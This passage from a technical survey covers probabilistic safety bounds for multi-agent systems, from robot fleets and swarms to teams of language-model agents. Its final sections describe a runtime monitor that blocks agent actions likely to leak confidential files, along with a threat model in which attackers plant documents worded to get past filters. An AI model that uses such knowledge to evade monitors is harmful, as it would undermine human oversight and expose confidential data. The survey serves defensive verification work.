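| Tree linking consecutive steps | 10.25 | 0.18 |
| Best lower bound | 16.74 | 2.44 |
| Simulation | – | 46.83 |

The tree of consecutive steps is a good compromise. For each step, it adds only the probability that the robot is inside an obstacle but was outside at the previous step. The total is the expected number of times the robot enters an obstacle, whereas the union bound gives the expected number of steps it spends inside one. Dividing a journey into shorter steps quickly pushes the union bound to 100 per cent but loosens the tree bound much more slowly.

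The errors reported in the paper imply that these paths had an average collision probability between 55 and 59 per cent, so the union bound must have been at or close to 100 per cent for almost every path. For a robot that rarely crashes, the error in percentage points would be far smaller.

Some planners instead treat the time steps as independent. Patil and Tanaka warn that this can overestimate or underestimate the risk, so the result is not a guaranteed bound.

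### Opponents who know too much

A coalition in a standard model checker sees the whole state and shares every plan, whereas real robots with weak radio links see and share much less. Giro and D'Argenio point out in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* that the standard way of computing worst-case probabilities overestimates them when components are loosely coupled and share little information.

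A game from Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, shows how large the effect can be. In warehouse terms, robot 1 enters one of five aisles, and two hostile robots stop it only if both of them choose the same aisle as robot 1. A third hostile robot sees where robot 1 goes but cannot block anything. The chance of stopping robot 1 depends on when the hostile robots can talk:

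| Communication | Chance of stopping robot 1 |
|---|---|
| Before and during the game | 100% |
| Only before the game | 20% |
| Never | 4% |

If the players can talk during the game, the lookout tells the two blockers the aisle. If they can talk only beforehand, the blockers agree on a random aisle and are right one time in five. If they can't communicate at all, each blocker has to guess separately.

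A bound that assumes full coordination would be 25 times too high for robots that cannot communicate, and each additional blocker would multiply that factor by five. The gap is much smaller in random games. Basilico and colleagues found that a team of two playing against one adversary gained only about 15 per cent from coordinating its choices when each player had many actions, and Celli and Gatti also found that teams lost very little when they couldn't communicate. But random payoffs seldom depend on several agents matching their choices exactly, as a blockade does, so these results don't show that coordination is unimportant in a warehouse.

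A more realistic worst case uses distributed schedulers. A scheduler is a rule for making the choices that a model leaves open, and it is distributed if each component decides alone. As *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) explains, a component may then use only what the others have already communicated to it. However, Giro and D'Argenio proved that no algorithm can compute, or even approximate, this worst case for every model.

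Analysts can still tighten the ordinary bound by counterexample-guided refinement, as *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata* (Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti, 2014) does. The analyst looks at the worst case that the model checker found, excludes it if it is impossible (in this setting, because a component used information it could not have had) and runs the check again. Analysts can also limit how much the opponents can remember. Berthon and colleagues argue for bounded-memory strategies in uncertain environments, but a bound computed this way does not cover an opponent with a longer memory.

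### Restricting others to plausible behaviour

Analysts can also exclude behaviour that they consider implausible. The social-law method described earlier allows only actions that are optimal for each agent's own task. In many models, the worst case is that one device never gets a turn. *Bounded Fairness for Probabilistic Distributed Algorithms* excludes this case by limiting how long a device can wait while others act, which is reasonable for sensor networks made of nearly identical devices.

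Cooperative agents may also be wrong about each other. In *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems*, Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu measure the effect of such mistakes. Each agent makes its own estimate of the environment, assumes that the others have the same estimate, computes the best plan for the whole team and carries out its own part. A model checker then combines the parts that the agents carry out and computes the probability that the team succeeds in the true environment. The effect of the faulty assumption is the difference between this probability and the best achievable one.

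The first example has two cars, one behind the other, and a pedestrian who may step onto a crossing. The pedestrian moves with probability 0.75 at each step, but the cars do not know this figure. Each car plans to stop if it estimates the probability to be above 0.5 and to go if below. If the front car expects the pedestrian to stay put, it drives on, while the rear car may expect the front car to stop. Such disagreements do not always lead to a crash, particularly when the front car is the one that drives on.

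Because the plans change only at 0.5, verifying four combinations covers every possible pair of estimates. The worst of the four is an exact worst case over the cars' beliefs and doesn't assume a hostile driver. Carr and colleagues found three different success probabilities among the four, with the highest when both cars' estimates were on the correct side of 0.5. A certificate that assumed shared estimates would give only the highest, which overstates the probability of success for the other combinations.

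In a second example, two cars cross a city where a construction crew keeps moving within an area that the cars have to guess. The cars did as well as possible whenever the leading car guessed correctly. If only the trailing car guessed correctly, they still avoided hitting each other. In this example, better information for the leading car helps more than the same information for the trailing car.

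The approach is fast once the plans exist. For three cars on the largest grid, verification took about 100 seconds, while computing the plans took 5,104. The more serious limitation is that somebody has to list the plausible beliefs and aims. The result does not cover a driver who ignores the crossing, because that driver is not on the list.

### Splitting ranges and grouping agents

Over-approximating an agent's behaviour loses information about which values occur together. Suppose an agent's penalty is x − x², where x lies between 0 and 1. A method that bounds the two terms separately finds a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the range into two equal parts and bounding each part lowers the result to 0.75, and four parts lower it to 0.5. Every result is a valid upper bound, but the work grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each of ten inputs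 into four parts gives more than a million combinations to bound.

For the sum measure, the analyst can narrow the gap by examining some agents together and adding up the groups' worst cases. In the delivery example, robots 1 and 2 never reach their worst cases in the same shift, because one case requires a crowded north aisle and the other a crowded south aisle. Their worst combined total is 5 minutes, so adding robot 3's worst case of 3 minutes gives a bound of 8. The true value is 7, and adding three separate worst cases gives 12. The choice of group matters, because pairing robot 3 with either of the others would lower the bound only to 10.

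Grouping also helps when agents strongly influence each other. A small-gain test treats a group as one agent, so influences within the group no longer make the test harder to pass. However, each group needs a joint model, which grows quickly with the number of agents in the group.

Garg and colleagues describe the choice of groups as an open problem. They cite work in which a controller that checked all the robots together completed more tasks than one that checked only pairs, because the pairwise checks were more cautious. Pairwise analysis can also be too optimistic. If robot 1 can avoid robot 2 only by moving into robot 3's path, each pair may look safe even though the three together are not.

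### Is a loose bound useful?

Loose bounds can reject safe systems. Patil and Tanaka note that a planner using the union bound may choose an unnecessarily cautious route, or find no route when one exists. Excess caution can also create dangers outside the model. Carr and colleagues describe an autonomous car that slows down for people who might step into the road. Drivers behind it lose patience and overtake dangerously, and a pedestrian may take the slowing car as an invitation to cross. They also mention many reports of other drivers hitting autonomous cars from behind. A certificate that covers only the car's own driving errors would not include these risks.

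However, tight bounds often depend on assumptions that fail in deployment. Garg and colleagues conclude that the theoretical guarantees of learned certificates and safe multi-agent reinforcement learning do not hold in practice. For example, the proof for Gu and colleagues' training method requires exact knowledge of future costs and a starting policy that already satisfies the limits, but practical versions have neither.

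The slack in a loose bound sometimes absorbs such errors, but nobody chose its size or which errors it covers. The predators' guarantee is both loose and doubtful. At α = 0.5, its allowance for learned distances lets the distance be too long in at most about 15 per cent of all states. A real game may visit those states far more often, and the proof does not account for this. The reward observed in simulation was still far above the guarantee, but this does not prove that the guarantee holds.

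A loose bound does no harm if it already meets the requirement. If an operator accepts a 12 per cent chance that at least one of ten agents fails, the union bound of 10 per cent is enough and needs no data on dependence. If the bound is too loose, the safest remedies need only more computing time, such as splitting ranges, solving exactly or grouping agents. Assumptions about dependence or other agents' behaviour should come later, because they can be wrong. For example, if linked pairs of agents fail together with probability 0.5 per cent, the tree bound is 5.5 per cent, which meets a limit of 6 per cent. If the true probability is 0.4 per cent, the bound becomes 6.4 per cent and the certificate is invalid.

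## How does the cost of verification grow with the number of agents?

If each robot has 100 possible states, three robots have a million joint states, less than half as many as the largest game in He and Parker's experiments. Each extra robot multiplies the number by 100, so ten robots have 10^20 joint states. Value iteration stores a number for every joint state, which would take 800 million terabytes at eight bytes per number. The number of joint actions also multiplies with each robot. If every robot can move in four directions, ten robots have about a million joint actions in each state.

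The time and memory needed for verification also depend on which property the analyst checks, and especially on how much the agents can see. Complexity classes group problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. In most of the results below, the input is the joint model, so even a method that visits each joint state only once needs 10^20 steps for ten robots.

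### What the agents can see

The easiest task is to check fixed policies, because only chance then affects the outcome. Each joint state has one unknown, the probability of a crash from that state, and one linear equation relating it to the next states. Solving these equations takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size. Problems that can be solved in polynomial time form the class P. But policies with memory enlarge the model. If each of ten robots remembers one yes-or-no fact, the number of joint states grows by a factor of up to 1,024.

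Finding the worst behaviour of a coalition that sees everything is a little harder. The coalition has a huge number of possible policies, but value iteration does not have to check each one. The worst action in a state depends only on the values of the possible next states, so value iteration can choose the action for each state separately. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) recalls that this problem is P-complete. It is among the hardest problems in P, so dividing the work between many processors probably won't speed it up much.

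An opponent that sees only part of the state has to act on its history of observations, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. For one such opponent and a deadline shorter than the number of states, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, and the program may need exponential time. It can process the histories one by one and reuse the same memory, because the worst action after one history does not depend on what the opponent would have done after another.

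This independence is lost when two agents see different things. The best action for robot 1 depends on what robot 2 is about to do, which depends on observations that robot 1 never had. The analyst therefore has to compare whole policies. A robot with five possible observations has about 12 million histories over ten steps, so with four actions it has 4^(12 million) policies.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that this problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. The proof turns a puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle gives a set of tile types, rules about which types may lie next to each other, and a number n, and asks whether tiles can fill an n × n grid. In the task, chance picks two positions on the grid and shows each agent only one of them.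 Each agent then names a tile type, and the team loses a point in any of these cases:

- The positions are the same but the types differ.
- The first agent's position is the top left corner and its type is not the one prescribed for that corner.
- The positions are next to each other and the two types may not be neighbours.

Neither agent knows the other's position, so the team is guaranteed never to lose a point only if both agents store the same complete, valid tiling. On a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, 40 coin flips are enough to pick the two positions at random, but each agent's policy needs more than a million entries. The model stays small because its state records only how the two positions relate.

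The difficulty comes from the agents' separate observations, and two agents are enough to cause it. It remains even when the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state, at least with three or more agents. Bernstein and colleagues show this by adding a third agent that observes the whole state but cannot act.

Their result concerns a team looking for a good plan, but replacing rewards with costs makes it a result about whether hostile agents with separate views can cause harm of at least K. If they can, the harmful joint policy is the evidence, and an analyst can check it in exponential time. A certificate has to show that no such policy exists, and nobody knows of comparably direct evidence for that. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve either version, and exact algorithms most likely need doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^n), in the worst case.

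Without a deadline, the problem is undecidable if agents with partial views remember everything they have seen, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Berthon and colleagues recall that this holds even for systems without chance. Roughly, agents with unlimited memory can be made to simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever stops.

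This helps to explain why model checkers usually assume a coalition that sees everything. The assumption replaces an intractable or undecidable problem with one in P, but the resulting bounds may be many times too high.

### Limiting what agents can remember

In February 2026, Berthon and colleagues showed that limiting the agents' memory makes the problem decidable again, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In their model, an agent's strategy is a small automaton with a fixed number of memory states, and each new observation can move it to a different state.

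This is more flexible than remembering the last few observations. Suppose a robot passes a blue or a red sign, waits for an unknown length of time and must then take the exit of the same colour. Two memory states are enough, one per colour. A robot that remembers only its last 50 observations fails whenever the wait is longer than 50 steps.

There are finitely many such automata. With two memory states, five observations and four actions, a robot has about a billion deterministic ones for a given starting memory. In principle, the analyst's program can try each combination for the coalition and check the worst that the remaining agents could then do. Berthon and colleagues assume that the remaining agents see and remember everything. This is conservative, but it keeps the check in P when each probability has its own error range. If those agents also had to act on partial observations, and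 without memory, the check would be co-NP-complete even with known probabilities.

The difficulty of the whole problem depends on how the probabilities may be wrong. In the paper's running example, two companies share a river, and at each step each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it. If only one company treats its water, the quality rises from normal to high with probability 0.5. If this probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, that company can guarantee the rise with probability only 0.45.

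Errors in different probabilities can also be linked. Suppose the quality rises to high with probability 0.5 + x and then stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is an unknown number between 0 and 0.25. The chance of high quality after two steps is (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), which is never below 0.375. If the analyst ignored the link and gave each probability its own range from 0.5 to 0.75, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Accounting for the link gives tighter bounds but makes the analysis harder, because a value of x that lowers the chance of high quality in one state may raise it in another.

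Berthon and colleagues place the problems in these classes:

| What may be wrong | Reaching a target, whatever the agents do | What coalitions with bounded memory can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability separately, by up to ε | P | Σ₂ᴾ |
| A fixed number of shared unknowns like x | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Any number of shared unknowns | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ᴿ |

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. NP ∩ co-NP contains the problems with both properties. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could get the answer to any NP question in a single step. ∀ℝ covers questions about whether a combination of polynomial inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. Σ₃ᴿ covers questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some z satisfies the inequalities?", where x,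 y and z are lists of real numbers.

The first column, which covers the empty-coalition queries described earlier, matters most for a fleet whose policies are already part of the model. With separate errors, these queries stay in P. The Σ₂ᴾ entries apply to nested questions, such as whether one coalition can keep the system in states from which another coalition could still rescue it. A non-nested question about one coalition is only in NP in the first two rows, because the strategy itself is a short proof. The maximum measure needs only non-nested questions.

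These are all upper bounds on the difficulty. Berthon and colleagues leave matching lower bounds open, so the true difficulty may rise less from row to row than these bounds do. They report no implementation. Every class in the table still takes the joint model as its input.

### Running-time bounds since October 2026

Complexity classes are too coarse to distinguish a problem that needs roughly 2^n steps from one that needs 2^√n. To argue for the larger number, researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the logic problem used to show that counting a neural network's unsafe inputs is hard.

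OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that also counts the solutions, and the exponent of its running time grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, and the result is formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Any lower bound on a verification problem's running time that assumed the hypothesis, or its stronger variant, has lost that support.

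Completeness results do not depend on the hypothesis, because they rest on translations of every problem in a class into the given one, and those translations still work. NEXP is also still proved to contain problems outside P, so decentralised planning still has no polynomial-time algorithm. Verification tools will not get faster either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

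### The cost of a maximum and of a sum

The maximum measure takes one query per agent, while the sum measure takes a single query if costs add up over time. Ten queries take about ten times as much computation as one. That increase is minor when adding one robot makes the joint model 100 times larger. Ten computers can also share the queries, and interchangeable robots need only one query between them.

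Neither calculation has to remember the costs so far. The expected value of the largest cost does. Suppose the scenario can obstruct one of two robots at each step. If it aims for the highest expected total, it makes no difference which robot it has obstructed before. If it aims for the highest expected value of the larger cost, it should concentrate on the robot that is already worse off, so each state has to include both running costs. For ten robots with between 0 and 5 near-misses each, there are 6^10 combinations of running costs:

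| Quantity | Queries | Growth of the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected number of near-misses for any robot | 10 | None |
| Expected total of near-misses | 1 | None |
| Expected value of the largest number of near-misses | 1 | Up to 60 million times |
| Probability that any robot has a near-miss | 1 | Up to twice |

The last quantity is cheap because a single yes-or-no entry records whether there has been a near-miss.

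The sum loses its advantage if an agent's cost is a peak rather than a total. For example, if a robot's cost is its deepest intrusion into a forbidden zone, the maximum measure depends only on the deepest intrusion by any robot at any time. Computing the sum requires each robot's deepest intrusion so far, so the state must again include these values.

In some settings, choosing a maximum or an average does not change the complexity class. Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviors*, define a logic whose formulas have values between 0 and 1, and the user may combine these values with any function that is easy enough to compute. In one example, a drone carries an object to a rescue point while a hostile drone chases it. A run scores 0 if the object never arrives, and otherwise its score is the smallest distance between the drones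 on the way. All agents see the whole state and nothing is random, so the problem is decidable even with unlimited memory. Each further level of nested strategy choices in the formula, as in "the carrier has a strategy such that, for every strategy of the pursuer, …", adds another exponential to the running time.

### Counting identical agents

If the agents are identical, the analyst can record how many are in each state instead of which ones. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy*, a paper on agents that interact in pairs, notes that this makes many verification problems decidable. A hundred agents with three states each have about 5 × 10^47 joint states but only 5,151 different counts. The reduction is smaller when each agent has many states. Ten robots with 100 states each still have about 4 × 10^13 counts.

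*Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) applies the same shortcut to actions, in systems where the next state depends only on how many agents take each action. For 100 agents with four actions, this reduces about 10^60 combinations of actions to 176,851 cases. In the paper's example, a commander distributes soldiers among the entry points of a fortress, and the method can check whether a given number of defenders can hold the fortress for a given number of days against any number of invaders. The conditions use only addition and comparison of whole numbers, and an algorithm can decide whether any statement of this kind is true.

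Counting discards the agents' identities. The counts record whether any robot has crashed and how many have, which is enough to compute the probability of any crash and the expected number of crashes, but not to tell whether the same robot had all the near-misses. A robot with a worn wheel also breaks the symmetry, although the analyst can model that robot separately and count the rest.

### Swarms of any size

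An operator may want a guarantee before deciding how many robots to buy. Parameterised verification can provide one by checking a property for every possible number of agents at once. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example that a restricted area should never contain two agents, however many agents are in the system.

No algorithm can solve this problem for every system, but some systems have a cutoff, a size at which correct behaviour implies correct behaviour at every larger size. The analyst then has to check only finitely many sizes. According to *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020), checking all sizes is sometimes easier than checking a single known size. A plausible reason is that exact numbers stop mattering when there are always spare agents to fill any role. Cutoffs also help with protocols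 that work only above a minimum number of participants, which a check of all sizes would reject. But *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), which uses cutoffs to check what agents know as well as what they do, notes that a cutoff need not exist.

These methods give yes-or-no answers. Lomuscio and Pirovano knew of no cutoff results for probabilities, and *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* uses an abstract model instead. The model represents each robot named in the property exactly, but for the others it records only which states contain at least one robot. When one of these other robots leaves a state, the model has no record of whether any remain there, so the scenario determines whether any do.

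Every run of a real swarm of any size has a counterpart in the abstract model. If the probability of harm in the abstract model is at most x, it is also at most x in every swarm larger than the smallest ones, which the program checks directly. But the abstract model also allows behaviour that no real swarm can produce, so its probability of harm may exceed x even when the probability in every real swarm is below x. In that case, the program reports failure, and the analyst still doesn't know whether the real swarms meet the limit.

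In one test, transmitters send messages over four channels while jammers try to block them. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a free channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one per round. These are the bounds on the probability that some messages are still missing at the end, for any number of transmitters and jammers:

| Messages to deliver | After 25 rounds | After 35 rounds | After 45 rounds |
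|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1935 | 0.0269 | 0.0026 |
| 14 | 0.9940 | 0.8650 | 0.5089 |

The largest case had about a million states and took just under five minutes. The bounds also seem tight. The figure of 0.1935 is exactly the chance of fewer than six successes in 25 attempts that each succeed with probability 0.3. A single transmitter would face these odds if enough jammers were present to block every channel.

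A bound for all sizes can also be uninformative even when it is the best possible. In another test, robots move along a track and should stop between 19 and 21 units from the start. Some have sensors that can be wrong by up to two units. When one of these robots reads 20 or more, it stops and signals the robots without sensors to stop. At 18 units, each sensor has a 20 per cent chance of showing 20, so the chance that at least one robot signals too early is 20 per cent with one sensor and 79 per cent with seven. The bound for all sizes is 1, and it cannot be improved because, with enough sensors, at least one will almost certainly misread. The exact model with seven sensor robots had 15.7 million states and took about 16 minutes.

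Such checks suit the maximum measure because, if all robots of a type are identical, a bound for one named robot holds for each of them. The expected total usually grows with the swarm, so it has no finite bound over all swarm sizes.

The main limitation is that the abstract model can grow exponentially with the number of states per robot. With 100 states there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of occupied states, far more than the 10^20 joint states of the ten robots. Some of these sets may be unreachable, but the method still works best for robots with few states.

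### Populations and neighbourhoods

For very large swarms, the analyst can track the share of agents in each state instead of the number. Kaza (2025), in *Distributional Reachability Analysis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, considers 100 drones on a grid of 100 cells, which have 100^100 joint states. The population model needs 100 shares, one for each cell, however many drones there are. Each step turns one list of shares into the next, or into a set of possible lists when the transition probabilities are uncertain. The analyst then checks whether any list in the set breaks a rule.

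A full list of the share of agents in each state gives more information than a few totals. Kaza describes two swarms that each have 60 per cent of their drones at the target and 2 per cent in restricted cells, but in one of them many of the remaining drones crowd around the no-fly zones. Even the full list does not show whether drones tend to fail together, so a population model is enough to calculate an expected total but not the probability of at least one violation.

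The amount of computation again depends on the number of states instead of the number of agents. One of Kaza's algorithms covers the possible distributions with a grid. For three states and shares in steps of 1/60, such a grid has 1,891 points. For 100 states and the same steps, it would have more than 10^44.

Sparse networks can reduce the number of joint states to check, even when the agents are not identical. Suppose each robot in a ring is affected only by the two robots next to it. An influence travels at most one robot per step, so a robot's cost over T steps depends only on that robot and the T robots on either side. The number of joint states still grows quickly with T, from a million for one step (three robots) to 10^18 for four steps (nine robots).

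For longer deadlines, the analyst can keep the three-robot models and include the behaviour of more distant robots in the scenario. Ten robots then need ten models of a million states each, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the fleet. The largest local result is an upper bound on the maximum measure, and the total of the local results is an upper bound on the sum measure. Both bounds may be too high because distant robots are treated as adversarial, and the total also adds worst cases that may never occur together. This approach suits a warehouse only if each robot keeps to its own zone, since robots that roam the whole floor can eventually meet any of the others.

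## Do these measures carry over to systems of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action, such as opening a file, running a command or messaging another agent. In a team, one agent might write code while a second reviews it. The definitions of the maximum and sum measures apply to such a team unchanged. An agent's cost might be the probability that it sends a confidential file to an outsider, and a scenario might be a task, a set of files and whatever an attacker has hidden in those files.

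Most methods for computing the measures do not carry over, because four of their assumptions fail:

- Finite states. An agent's next action can depend on all the text it has read. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 possible texts of just 100 fragments, so no program can list the states.
- Inputs with a meaningful distance. A certificate for a robot's neural network covers all sensor readings within a distance ε of the true one. Distances between texts are less useful, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction while a complete rewording may leave it the same.
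- Limited dependence. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.
- Fixed behaviour. A failure rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

### Agents that share a model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions with pairs of agents in which the first hands its work to the second. An ordinary program with no language model scored the missions. When both agents ran on mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one failed. Bad work from the first agent may explain part of this overlap, but giving the second agent a different model weakened the association significantly, so sharing a model also contributes to it.

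Suppose two agents each fail on 10 per cent of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 per cent. But if both fail on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one does, they fail together on about 9.5 per cent of all missions, and the second agent is almost useless as a backup. If a mission instead fails whenever either agent fails, the same overlap lowers the failure rate from 19 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the failure rate when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes, and overestimates it when every agent has to succeed.

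Switching to another company's model may not help much. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no significant further reduction when the second model came from a different vendor, compared with using a different model from the same vendor. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors.

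*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that if two models succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they agree more often than independence predicts, even without any meaningful dependence. This doesn't affect an operator who wants the failure rate over a fixed mix of tasks, but it matters if the type of task is part of the scenario, because the dependence within one type may be much weaker than the overall figure.

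Shared errors also reduce the benefit of asking several agents. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.679. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.679)). A market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time (± 5.2 points), while a single agent was right 70.2 per cent of the time. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) prove a guarantee for choosing among several agents' answers, but it relies on most of the agents being benign, and benign agents that make the same error could still outvote a correct one.

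Failure rates for whole systems are easy to underestimate. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75 per cent of multi-agent failures in its tests were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without an error message. If the true failure rate were 4 per cent, an operator who counted only error messages would record about 1 per cent.

### Two filters and an unknown dependence

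*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent breaks a policy and makes no assumptions about which failures happen together.

Suppose a document passes through two filters before an agent emails it. In tests, the first filter missed confidential text in 10 per cent of documents and the second in 5 per cent, but nobody tested them together. If x is the probability that both miss, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

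| | Second filter misses | Second filter works |
|---|---|---|
| First filter misses | x | 0.10 − x |
| First filter works | 0.05 − x | 0.85 + x |

No probability can be negative, so x must lie between 0 and 0.05. If the text leaks only when both filters miss it, the probability of a leak is x, which is at most 0.05, ten times the 0.005 that independence would give. If the filters check different documents and either miss causes a leak, the probability of a leak is 0.15 − x, which is highest at x = 0. The most harmful dependence differs between policies, so the method has to search for it for each policy.

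The full method runs inside a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out:

1. The monitor starts from basic facts, such as "this file is sensitive" or "the redaction tool fails", each with a range of probabilities. For tools, the upper limit is a Clopper–Pearson bound from tests. (As before, the chances of error in several such limits add up.)
2. It follows the agent's commands using a fixed rule for each tool. A copy is sensitive if the original is, a merged file if either source is, and a redacted file if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed.
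3. It considers every combination of true and false facts that the rules allow. A linear program then finds the probabilities for these combinations that fit the known ranges and make a violation as likely as possible.
4. It blocks the action if this worst case reaches a set threshold.

In the paper's example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second and sends the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The redacted file is sensitive with probability at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1. The merged file is therefore sensitive with probability at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.272, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would let the agent send the file.

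Every additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so the practical version keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For 30 facts, that means 465 numbers instead of about a billion. The practical version requires these numbers to satisfy a condition that holds for every probability distribution, so the bound is never too low. It may be too high, because some sets of numbers satisfy the condition without matching any distribution.

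### Tests and threat model

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on sequences of shell commands and on records of agents using tools. They left out complex cases so that they could compute the exact worst case for comparison, and they generated the probabilities at random instead of measuring them. The table gives the percentage of dangerous command sequences that each method blocked, where "dangerous" means that the exact worst case reaches the threshold:

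| Threshold | New method | Independence, probabilities drawn from their ranges | Independence, upper limits of the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 60.0 | 95.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 70.2 | 83.0 |
| 80% | 100 | 63.6 | 93.9 |

The new method blocked no safe sequences in this test and took about 0.2 seconds on average. At thresholds of 20 and 80 per cent, most of the missed sequences seem to result from not using the upper limits. The paper instead attributes the low figures in the third column to the independence assumption, but the last column comes from a later experiment that also assumes independence, and its figures are much higher. The perfect score measures agreement with the exact calculation, not how often a real agent would leak a file.

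The bound also loosens as an agent handles more files. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5 per cent probability of being sensitive, the worst-case probability for the merged file is 100 per cent. Someone also has to write a rule for each tool, which is hard when agents write and run their own scripts.

In the threat model, an attacker can influence the agent's instructions and the data it reads, and knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates, but cannot bypass the monitor or change the policy. The method also assumes that attackers cannot influence the measured failures, either because the tools receive only trusted inputs or because they resist manipulation. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do not test this assumption, which is strong because an attacker who can plant a document can word it to get past a filter. If an attacker could always defeat the second filter in the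 example above, the worst-case probability that both filters miss would rise from 5 to 10 per cent. It would be 100 per cent if the attacker could always defeat both.

### From one agent to several

The method treats a single agent with tools, but the same optimisation could cover a team because the facts need not all concern one agent. Suppose agent 1 leaks only if both filters miss and agent 2 leaks if either does. Their separate worst cases are 5 and 15 per cent, so the maximum measure is 15 per cent. The sum measure is also 15 per cent, not the 20 per cent obtained by adding the separate worst cases. If x is the probability that both filters miss, the agents leak with probabilities x and 0.15 − x, which add up to 0.15 for any x.

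Bhardwaj and colleagues do apply this kind of optimisation to several agents, and they tighten it with measurements of how often agents fail together. In the filter example, if joint tests showed that both filters miss at most 2 per cent of documents, the worst case for both missing would fall from 5 to 2 per cent. For a chain of four agents, ten measured rates guaranteed a success probability of only 24.6 per cent, and fourteen raised this to 41.2. (Four agents and six pairs make ten, so the other four are presumably the groups of three.)

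Even under the better figure, the chain could fail in 59 per cent of runs. An operator with logs of complete runs could bound the failure rate by counting failures, so the optimisation is most useful when tests cover only some of the agents at a time. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against filling the gaps with a standard statistical model of dependence. If the model is wrong, more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

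### Layered contracts

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting an agent's safety into three contracts, one for each layer. Its example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit residents in their rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the rules before the robot observes anything. The second checks that conditions in the building permit the robot to operate. The third controls speed, force and distance while the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee holds with some probability and serves as the next layer's assumption.

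If the layers succeed with illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, their failure probabilities are 5, 10 and 8 per cent, which add up to 23 per cent. By the union bound, the robot is therefore safe with probability at least 77 per cent. A second formula multiplies the first layer's success probability by the probability that each later layer succeeds given that the earlier ones did. With assumed values of 0.94 and 0.96 for the later layers, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86 per cent.

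A third formula is wrong. It assumes that each pair of layers fails together with probability 2 per cent and adds all three overlaps to 77 per cent, which gives 83 per cent. This is supposed to be a lower bound, but it is higher than the exact value of 82.6 per cent that the paper calculates from the same inputs. The tree bound described earlier is valid only if the pairs do not form a loop, and these three do. Adding only two of the overlaps gives a valid bound of 81 per cent.

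The main objection is that nobody can calculate the component probabilities from the model, so operators must estimate them, and do so again whenever the model changes. The 0.95, for instance, is a guess based on published tests of other safeguards. Bensalem and colleagues raise this problem, and call their formulas a target for certification rather than certificates ready for use.

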